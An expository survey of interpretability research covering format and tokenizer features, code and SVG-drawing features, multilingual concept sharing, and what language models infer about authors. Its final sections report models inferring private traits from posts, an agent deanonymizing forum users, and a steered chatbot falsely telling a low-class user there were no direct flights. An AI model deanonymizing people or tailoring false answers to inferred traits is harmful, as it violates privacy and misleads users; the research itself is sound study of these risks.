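In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the smallest dictionary for their one-layer transformer, with 512 entries, had a single feature for base64. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, an example of feature splitting, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

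One of the three features responds mainly to letters and another to digits. They promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature promotes digits much less. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which splits "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp" and never separates "8" from "9". A single-digit token is therefore unlikely to be followed by another, even if the encoded file is completely random.

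At first, the third feature seemed to follow no rule. Its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, suggested that it responds to base64 that encodes readable text. The passages that activated it most contained stretches that decode to such text, while the top passages for the other two features did not.

The model could do this by decoding the base64 or by using a simpler clue. In ASCII, the standard code for plain English text, every byte starts with a 0 bit, so the first character in each group of four base64 characters must come from the first half of the base64 alphabet, A to Z or a to f. A model could learn that the other characters never appear in those positions without recovering a single word. The top passages are consistent with both explanations.

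The tokenizer also affects features for other scripts. It has no single token for many Arabic and Chinese characters, so it splits each of them in two. The main Arabic feature usually responds only to the second half of a character, and a different feature responds to the first. In Chinese, the most common characters have their own tokens. One Chinese feature responds to first halves, and another responds to both second halves and whole characters, because a new character can start after either. People don't need to group whole characters with the second halves of other characters to read Chinese.

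To check how much of this structure came from the text alone, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. They found many features for single tokens and others that responded to parts of code or mathematical text, but couldn't make much sense of the second group. The structure in the original dictionary therefore depends on what the transformer learned.

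### Format features in larger models

Format features also appear in models with more layers. In January 2024, Anthropic listed features from an eight-layer transformer. The last layer had features for Hebrew, code for typesetting mathematics, and base62, which is base64 without its two symbols. The researchers had the impression that layers 4 to 6 held the most abstract features, such as one for conflicts between people. They were looking for features relevant to safety, so the list isn't a representative sample. It has only one label for base62, so we can't tell from it whether the base64 features split in the same way.

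Templeton and colleagues studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet partly because they expected to find abstract features there. If format features are concentrated near the output, a survey of the middle layers will undercount them.

### Do separately trained models agree?

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activity correlated best with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched single neurons. The main base64 feature had a correlation of 0.85, and a feature that responds to DNA sequences had one of 0.92.

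The agreement between the two models is good evidence that the features aren't accidents of one model's starting weights. But the models shared their text, tokenizer and design, so a quirk of the tokenizer should appear in both. Their agreement also can't show that a feature stands for anything outside the text, let alone that people have the same concept. Anthropic researchers had already found neurons for base64, hexadecimal code and words in capitals in some earlier models. Those models offer a slightly stronger test, because they had a different design and somewhat different training data.

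Similarities between models also extend to less meaningful text, such as spacing. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how tokens relate to the components of four small models that started from different random weights. The maps had much the same overall shape, including a "fin" of spacing tokens.

Later studies found less agreement between individual features, even within one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared two autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values. Only 30% of about 131,000 features had a close counterpart. The share was 42% in the much smaller Pythia-160m, where many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026),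 which tested Gemma and Llama models, found a close one-to-one match for fewer than 4% of features.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Bricken and colleagues' 0.72. The later studies compared the features' directions and required one-to-one matches, while Bricken and colleagues compared their activity and let several features share a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose also found that autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty, the kind Bricken and colleagues used, agree with each other more than the newer type do.

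In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They then compared stable features, which reappeared almost every time, with unstable ones, which almost never did. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Deleting unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features.

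Features for bits of spelling and formatting probably reflect something real in the model rather than noise. Like dense features, the unstable features of different runs differed individually but covered much the same region of the model's vector space. The feature for base64, which is also a surface format, recurred in a separately trained model.

### Errors and functions in code

Templeton and colleagues' "code error" feature responds to bugs in several programming languages, but not to typing mistakes in prose. To find out what it does, they forced it to unusual values in three tests:

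- **High, with correct code:** the model made up an error message.
- **Strongly negative, with faulty code:** the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.
- **Strongly negative, with a prompt for a new line of code added:** the model rewrote the code without the bug.

The last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt. Still, the tests suggest that the feature does more than respond to certain suspicious-looking characters, since it affects what the model predicts the program will do.

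Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, but not when the code defined it as multiplication. It was also active when "bar" called another function that did the addition. When the researchers forced the feature on in code that involved no addition, the model behaved as if it had to add. Since the name is arbitrary, the feature must respond to what the function does.

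Other features represent concepts that both programmers and non-programmers would recognise. One that responds to software backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, also responds to photographs of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Most of the basic code features are much narrower. They mark elements of syntax, much like the colour highlighting in a code editor, and those for Python carry over to some extent to Java but not to Haskell, a more distant language.

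### Does a model represent correct code?

A model might recognise a bug in code it reads without being able to tell whether its own program will work. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that predict whether the model's program will be correct before it starts its answer. They used short Python problems, each with three tests that a correct program has to pass.

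The best feature for predicting failure flagged 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.821. The best feature for predicting success had an F1 score of only 0.504. It made formatting tokens more likely, and Tahimic and Cheng think it responds to tidy code rather than correct code. They conclude that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no corresponding representation of correctness.

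The difference between the scores is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The reported figures imply that between 56% and 71% of the answers were wrong. If 70% were wrong, predicting a wrong answer every time would score 0.82. On a measure that doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers, both features scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Tahimic and Cheng also tried to improve the model's programs by pushing its internal state along the direction of a third feature, which was active more often before correct answers. This fixed 4% of the incorrect programs and broke 15% of the correct ones. When they stopped the model from using that direction, 84% of the correct programs broke, compared with 19% for an unrelated direction. But the model then tended to write comments or nothing, so it may have lost the ability to start writing code rather than information about what makes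 code correct.

### Neurons shared between programming languages

The same program can look different in two programming languages. If a model represents what the program does, some of its internal state should stay the same. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, describe a loop that CodeLlama 7B had to translate from Java to Rust. Rust uses two dots for a range of numbers. When the researchers converted the model's intermediate states into tokens, they got words such as "range", "interval" and "until", which aren't keywords in either language.

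They also looked for neurons specific to one language by comparing how often each neuron was active in 11 programming languages and English. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found such neurons for most languages but had trouble with Java and C#, which resemble several others.

That trouble may come partly from the method. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, also measured how much each neuron affected the model's predictions. In the same model, switching off the Java neurons they found this way lowered the success rate on Java problems by 44% and on C++ problems by 9%. Switching off Java neurons chosen by activity alone slightly raised the success rate on Java.

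315 neurons were specific to Go. Without them, the model solved 4% of the Go problems instead of 35%, but did nearly as well as before on Python. Models didn't always separate languages as a programmer would. Switching off the Python neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also cut its JavaScript score from 41% to 9%, but doing the same in a larger Qwen model had almost no effect on JavaScript.

Yin and colleagues also report "concept layers" in the middle of both models, where versions of a function in different languages have very similar vectors and a probe for syntax performs worst. High similarity alone proves little, since any two pieces of code may have similar average vectors. Kargaran and colleagues used a stricter test, checking whether a program was closer to its own translation than to any other program. Near the end of the network, this was true about 90% of the time. But the translations used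 the same variable names, so the model may have matched the names instead of what the programs do.

### Eyes, smiles and a dog's collar

Pictures written as text are a better test, because a drawing of an eye needn't share a single word with a sentence about one. SVG is a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes and coordinates. Here is a simple face:

```
<circle cx="60" cy="60" r="50"/>
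<circle cx="42" cy="48" r="6"/>
<circle cx="78" cy="48" r="6"/>
<path d="M 38 76 Q 60 98 82 76"/>
```

The first circle is the head, the two small ones are eyes, and the last line is a smile. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to eyes in drawings like this, to the "@" signs used as eyes in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), and to prose about eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed all labels and comments from the drawings. They found similar features in newer models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

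The feature depends on context, so it doesn't respond to "@" alone, and it responds to a small circle only after a larger one that could be a face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, the response disappeared, because a transformer's state at each token depends only on the tokens before it. A person reading the code one line at a time would have the same difficulty.

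The model also made understandable mistakes. In a drawing of a dog, a "mouth" feature normally responded most to the curve of the jowl. When the researchers moved the code for the curves away from the code for the eyes, the feature responded most to the collar, a red rounded rectangle.

The researchers then asked Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face like one in the prompt while they changed the strength of a feature that promotes the word "smile". Making it strongly negative produced a frown, and making it less negative produced a straight mouth. A feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. This is strong evidence that the features help the model draw, as well as recognise drawings. It doesn't show how common such features are, because the researchers found the ones for drawing by searching for features that respond to ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes and cats. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

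### Concept, format or tokenizer?

A useful way to sort these features is to ask what can change while the feature stays active.

| Feature | What can change | What it depends on | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Prose, ASCII art or SVG; the colour | Something that could be a face | An everyday concept |
| Function that adds | The function's name | What the function does | An everyday concept in code |
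| Code error | The programming language | A mistake in code, not in prose | A programmer's concept |
| Base64 letters | The encoded file | The base64 alphabet | A format |
| Base64 digits | The encoded file | How the tokenizer groups digits | The format and the tokenizer |
| Whole Chinese character or second half | The character | Where the tokenizer splits characters | The tokenizer |

If a tokenizer gave every digit its own token, a single digit in base64 would no longer make another digit less likely, so a model trained with it should not need that part of the digit feature. The eye feature should still form with that tokenizer.

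Base64 and SVG are human inventions with names, so one could argue that a model that represents them has learned human concepts. This seems right for a feature that represents base64 as a whole, because an engineer who spots an encoded attachment in an email uses the same concept.

But people can invent something without having a concept for every regularity in it. One group of engineers chose the base64 alphabet and another designed the tokenizer, and neither had any reason to plan how a single digit would help predict the next token. That rule follows from the two inventions together, and Bricken and colleagues worked it out only after finding the feature. Like most describable features, this one is easy to understand once explained, but it is a poor example of a concept the model took from the people who wrote the text.

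The reply is weaker for DNA, because people chose the four letters but not their order. In the 4,096-entry dictionary, one feature covered all DNA sequences and promoted groups of letters such as "AGT" and "GCC". The small model had apparently learned what a genetic sequence looks like in print, but there was no sign that it distinguished one kind of sequence from another.

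## Experiments across languages and whether models think in English

Languages divide the world differently. Spanish uses one word, "dedo", for both fingers and toes. French has "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, where English has only "know". If a model's concepts follow words, a model trained on several languages should either have a different set of concepts for each language or use the concepts of the language it has seen most for all of them.

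Many language models are trained mostly on English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7% of the training text for Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, but the full training text was two trillion tokens, so each language still had billions. Llama 2 can use both languages, and many people assumed that it does so by working in English and translating at the end.

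### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

In its last step, a transformer turns its final vector into a score, or logit, for each token. The vectors in earlier layers have the same length, so researchers can apply this step to them too. This method, called the logit lens, shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer.

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts with only one sensible continuation. In one task, the model saw four foreign words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word such as the French "fleur", and had to supply the Chinese for "flower", 花. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed three phases:

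| Layers | What the logit lens shows | What the researchers think the model is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost equal probabilities for all tokens | Putting the pieces of the input together |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English word, "flower" | Working with an abstract concept |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word, 花 | Turning the concept into a word |

The two smaller Llama 2 models followed the same pattern. The detour through English was weaker when the model only had to copy a word, and it almost disappeared when the word was Chinese. Wendler and colleagues suspect this is because of the tokenizer. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. If they are right, some of the detour reflects how the tokenizer splits words in other languages.

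### Why the English words may mislead

The logit lens outputs only tokens, so it shows a word in some language even if the vector belongs to none. Suppose a model uses the same vector for the concept of a flower in every language, and this vector gives "flower" a score of 3 and 花 a score of 1. The English word could score higher simply because the model has had more training in turning concepts into English words. If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 88%. If a later layer then added a component for writing in Chinese that raised the score of 花 by 4, the lens would give 花 88%. It would show an English word at the earlier layer and a Chinese one at the later layer, although the model never translated from English.

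Wendler and colleagues favour an explanation like this. They measured how closely Llama 2's internal vectors align with its token vectors. Until about layer 70, the alignment was only around 20% of the typical level among the token vectors, and it then rose to 30%. Most of what the middle layers contain therefore has little effect on the word the lens shows. They conclude that the model works with concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. They acknowledge that they know little about how the concepts are arranged, because the lens doesn't show the rest of the vector.

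*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) generalises this idea. Its name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from "spokes", regions that each handle one sense. In a language model, the spokes would be languages and kinds of data. The paper reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar vectors in the middle layers, and that the logit lens decodes these vectors into words from the language that dominated training. It reports similar behaviour for arithmetic, pictures and sound. Interventions that used English also steered how the models handled input that was not in English. On this hypothesis, English has no special status, so the logit lens should show Chinese words in the middle layers of a model trained mainly on Chinese.

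### Changing the concept and keeping the language

The logit lens only observes a model. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to check whether the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B represents a concept separately from its language. They used one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the internal state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

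| Layer of the patch | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

A patch in layers 12 to 16 changed the language but not the concept. At this position, the model apparently determines the output language before the concept. To change the concept and keep the language, the researchers replaced the state of the French word for "lemon" from a given layer onwards. When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model produced the Chinese word for "book".

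A model could still pass both tests with a separate concept of a book for each language and a procedure for translating between every pair. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same word in five languages. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and a language part,

z = z(book) + z(language)

then the average keeps z(book) intact and blurs only the language. If each language has its own concept, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more likely than a vector from a single language did. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models.

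One of the five source words was Chinese, which may have helped the model produce the Chinese answer. But Llama 2 could also write definitions from averaged vectors, and in one version it wrote them in French although the source prompts contained no French. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when asked directly.

This is good evidence for shared concepts, but only for those that almost every language has a word for, such as a lemon. Even someone who thinks that the model's concepts are really English would expect it to use one vector for the word "lemon" and its translations.

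### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked for the parts of such a shared mechanism by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced the answer to features for smallness, opposites and largeness, along with features that track the language of the text. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

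The researchers then replaced one part at a time:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The word.** They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from English. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- **The language.** They replaced the features that identify the language. Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

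The first swap required setting the synonym features to six times their normal activity, which is far from ordinary use. But it began to work at about four times normal in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share the mechanism.

To see whether this holds beyond a few short prompts, the researchers compared the features active on whole paragraphs and their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, and the overlap was low near the input and output and higher in the middle layers. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet.

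A preliminary follow-up by Anthropic found that the model's features for matching English and French texts overlap more when the texts are longer. Some features track position in a text regardless of its meaning, and these could have inflated the scores. But for most matching paragraphs, features overlapped more in the last sentences than in the first, even though the last sentences were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, features overlapped less in the last sentences than in the first. This suggests that the shared features become more specific to the content as the model processes more of the text.

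English still has an advantage in Haiku. The shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The researchers describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

More abstract concepts can also carry over between languages. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories in five languages for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception. For each contrast, they subtracted the average internal vector for one kind of story from the average for the other. A direction computed from four of the languages still separated the stories in the fifth almost perfectly in three models, with a median AUC of at least 0.997. However, all the stories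 for a contrast were based on the same one-sentence description, so a Russian story about honesty may contain little that is specific to Russian ideas of honesty.

### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English is more than the language models write in by default. Earlier tests with the logit lens had used single words, so they had four open models write whole sentences. For each word, they checked whether the lens showed its English equivalent in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. In general, nouns and verbs appeared first in English more often than grammatical words did.

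The figures for Mandarin are the easiest to interpret, because no Chinese word is spelled like an English one:

| Model | Languages the developers trained it on | Mandarin words that first appeared in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

English appeared less often in models trained on more languages, but the four models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause. All four figures come from the logit lens, which can't distinguish thinking in English from using a shared concept that lies nearest to an English word.

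In the second experiment, which did not use the lens, Schut and colleagues pushed a model towards a topic. They took its internal vector for sentences about the topic, subtracted its vector for sentences without the topic, and added the difference while the model was writing. They did this for 72 words in five languages, and counted a success if the new sentence was coherent and contained the target word. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that the source language would make little difference if concepts were entirely neutral between languages.

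This is the best evidence for a real English advantage, but it doesn't show that the concepts are English. A model trained on far more English than other languages may extract the same concept more accurately from English sentences. The vectors for a given concept were also fairly similar across languages, particularly in the early middle layers.

Schut and colleagues also mixed Llama's internal state for "the capital of Canada" with its state for the same phrase in another language. Llama still named the right city, and changing the proportions of the mixture mainly changed the language of the answer, with a bias towards English. This result fits the view that Llama represents facts in a form shared across languages, with a separate component for language, at least as well as it fits the view that Llama stores facts in English.

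### Neurons that connect the languages

If languages share a region in the middle of the network, something has to move the input into it. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that do this in LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They located the centre of the vectors for sentences in one language and the centre of a region shared with English. They scored each neuron by how far its output moved a sentence towards the shared centre in layers 1 to 20, or back towards the language's own centre in layers 21 to 32.

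Next they switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of the first kind, about 0.2% of the total, and asked LLaMA3-8B factual questions that it had previously answered fairly well. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct words.

| Language | Score before | Change without the transfer neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
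| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

These neurons clearly matter, but the pattern is odd if they mainly carry a language to the shared region. Italian and Dutch start close to English and have the shortest distance to cover, yet the damage was greatest for them. The neurons may do something else as well. The study also assumed that the shared region is centred on English, so it can't test that assumption. It did find that Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English, even in the middle layers.

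Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They counted a neuron as shared if deleting it noticeably changed the model's output in all six languages. Newer models had more shared neurons relative to neurons that mattered for only some languages. Among models of the same series and similar size, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores on multilingual tests. Deleting a shared neuron also tended to do relatively more damage in newer models.

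The trend agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger models share more features, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because some series contain only three models and newer models tend to improve in many ways at once. Chen and colleagues also classed a neuron as "exclusive" to a language unless it mattered in all six, so many "exclusive" neurons could matter in five.

### Does a second language change English concepts?

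All these models learned their languages together, so none can show what their English concepts would have been without the other languages. To find out, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models of 310 million parameters in *Double Trouble*. Some learned only English, and the rest learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

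Two separately trained models can store the same arrangement of concepts in different directions. The researchers therefore rotated one model's vectors until 3,000 common English words matched the other's as closely as possible. They then took 1,000 other English terms and measured where each fell along 50 contrasts, such as white and red. "Wedding dress", for example, might lie nearer to red in a model that had also learned Chinese. They averaged the differences between the two models and subtracted the average difference between English-only models that began from different random seeds:

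excess = D(English, bilingual) − D(English, English with another seed)

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons. A bilingual model sees less English than an English-only model if both train for the same length of time, and it has to train for longer to see as much. The researchers therefore ran one version with equal training time and another with equal amounts of English. They ran each version both with the same English documents for the two models and with different ones.

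| What the two models had in common | Median excess | Average difference between seeds | Excess as a share of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
| Total training, same documents | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total training, different documents | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

The second language therefore added a little to the differences that arise by chance. The effect was close to zero in the tokens' initial vectors and largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing between languages.

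It is less clear that the meanings of the second language caused the effect. Each comparison leaves either the amount of English or the total amount of training unequal, and either could shift the vectors. The baseline for each length of training comes from only three pairs of English-only models, so if those pairs happened to be unusually alike, every comparison that uses them would come out too high. The effect was also at least as large for words for physical things, including body parts, as for cultural words, so it doesn't look like the transfer of particular customs.

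Mukherjee and colleagues point out that one term can move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. Since they trained each bilingual model from only one seed, and changing the seed alone produces much larger differences on average, any single such movement could be due to chance. They also measured only internal vectors, so the study doesn't show whether the models would write anything different.

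### Separate models and separate brains

A model trained only on Chinese can't route its concepts through English. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three versions of BERT, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language. For each pair of models, they used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up the two models' vectors, then tested it on the other half. The average correlation, measured relative to untrained models, was 0.054 in the first layer, rose to 0.154 in the later middle layers and fell to 0.116 in the last.

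Separately trained models therefore arrive at partly similar arrangements, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. But a correlation of 0.154 is low and leaves plenty of room for differences between languages. These models also learned by filling in missing words rather than by predicting the next token.

The researchers then used fMRI recordings of 112 native speakers of the three languages who had listened to the book. For each listener, they fitted a regression that predicted brain activity from the vectors of the BERT model for that person's language. They tested the predictions on a held-out part of the story and compared them with the activity of people who had heard it in another language. A regression fitted to an English speaker also predicted activity in French and Chinese speakers, in much the same regions and almost as well. These predictions were clearly weaker in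 areas that process speech sounds.

This is good evidence that speakers of different languages represent the story's content in similar ways, and that models trained on text capture some of what they share. We can learn less from it about where languages differ, because a professional translator tries to keep the meaning the same, which is easier with a children's book than with most texts. The listener's language still made a difference. When the researchers replaced the English text with translations and took the vectors from a multilingual BERT, the vectors from languages more similar to English predicted English speakers' brain activity better.

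### Words with no English equivalent

For "book" and "lemon", it hardly matters whose concept the model uses. Dumas and colleagues mention a harder case they did not test, the German word "Waldeinsamkeit", which means the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Three views of multilingual models lead to different predictions for such words.

| View | How the model represents "Waldeinsamkeit" | What experiments should find |
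|---|---|---|
| English concepts | As a mixture of English concepts such as "forest" and "solitude" | The middle layers lose distinctions that English has no words for |
| Language-neutral concepts | As a concept that a text in any language can activate | A good English description activates the same features as the German word |
| Language-tinted concepts | As a shared concept whose associations depend on the languages in training | Adding German to the training text moves the English "solitude" closer to "forest" |

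Taken literally, the first view does not easily explain how a model that writes good French chooses correctly between "savoir" and "connaître". The model could make the choice in its last layers, since "savoir" often comes before a clause and "connaître" before a person's name. Researchers could test this by looking for the distinction in the middle layers of a model that is reading French and doesn't need to write either word.

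The experiments best support shared concepts with a bias towards English, at least for everyday words. The evidence for tinting is weaker, and the effect seems small. It would matter more for words like "Waldeinsamkeit", where anyone making the weak claim has to specify whose concepts they mean. If the first view is right, a model trained mostly on English could have an English speaker's concepts but lack some of a German speaker's, even if it could use the German words correctly.

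Researchers could test this directly by adapting the method for defining averaged vectors. They would copy the internal state for "Waldeinsamkeit" from a German sentence into an English prompt that asks for a definition. If the model described only loneliness, the word's reference to the forest would have been lost. A full definition would favour the second or third view, though a rich enough mixture of English concepts might also produce one.

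## What models infer about authors, and signals in text that people cannot see

A model has to identify what language a text is in to predict it well. It also helps to infer other facts about the writer, such as where they live, how old they are and what they believe, because these affect what they write next.

### Two writers and one sentence

Suppose a British writer and an American writer both begin a sentence with "She put the suitcases in the". The British writer continues with "boot" 60% of the time and "trunk" 2% of the time, and the American does the reverse. If the model assigns equal probability to both writers, it should give "boot" a probability of ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.31. If "boot" does come next, the loss is 1.17.

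Now suppose the spelling "colour" appeared a page earlier, and the British writer is 19 times as likely to use it. The probability that the writer is British rises to 95%, the probability of "boot" rises to 0.57, and the loss falls to 0.56. A model could get this benefit by memorising that "boot" tends to follow "colour", but it would also need to link "colour" to "lorry", "queue" and thousands of other words. It takes less capacity to keep one guess about the writer and use it everywhere.

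*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) extends this reasoning to beliefs and aims. Someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably has other unusual opinions, and a model has to infer them to predict the rest of the page. To test the idea, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. By the fifth token of an article, a linear probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first kind of author, it generated statements typical of that kind 89% of the time.

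Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron predicted whether a film review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Setting the neuron to a very high or very low value determined whether the network wrote praise or complaints. In both experiments, the network inferred something about the author without any labels and used that inference when generating text. This fits the simulator view, on which the opinions belong to a character and not to the network.

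### Guessing traits from ordinary posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worse on age (78%), education (68%) and income (63%). In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

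The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. It had therefore relied partly on explicit mentions, but could often infer location from local slang and other context.

Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to reveal such facts, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for typical posts. They also labelled the profiles themselves, using search engines and the names of the forums. The scores therefore measure agreement with well-informed human readers, and the test could not include traits that no reader could infer.

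Models can also use a person's traits to work out who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that used the internet to identify pseudonymous users of the Hacker News forum from their profiles and posts.

When models guess wrongly about an author, their mistakes can resemble human stereotypes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, while three of the other models scored between 23% and 35% (chance is 33%). Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points but had no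 detectable effect on the weakest three. Many people also treat formality as a sign of age, but three texts are too few to show how common this error is among models.

These tests show that models can use information about a writer when someone asks for it, but not how the models represent that information. GPT-4 may have recalled a fact about hook turns only when the question required it, without representing the writer as a Melburnian while processing the post.

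### A chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a representation inside a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had language models play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, then trained linear probes on the conversations. The probes identified these traits in new conversations with 94% to 98% accuracy.

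Those figures are less impressive given that Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same traits about as well from the wording of the conversations alone. A probe that does no better than this may be detecting the user's vocabulary, which the model has to represent anyway. The same doubt applies to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), which later estimated the ages of 300 authors from a tiny part of a Qwen model's internal memory. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age, but a prediction from the authors' words would be much harder to beat than a constant guess.

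Chen and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. They pushed the model's internal state towards one value of a user trait or its opposite while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the kinds of user. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait, where guessing would give 50%. The effects could be hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed its internal state towards a user of low social class, it claimed there were no direct flights.

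The directions that changed the model's answers most came from a second set of probes, which the researchers trained on the end of the user's last message. These probes were slightly less accurate at reading the traits than the first set, so the direction that best predicts a trait need not be the one that most affects the model's answers.

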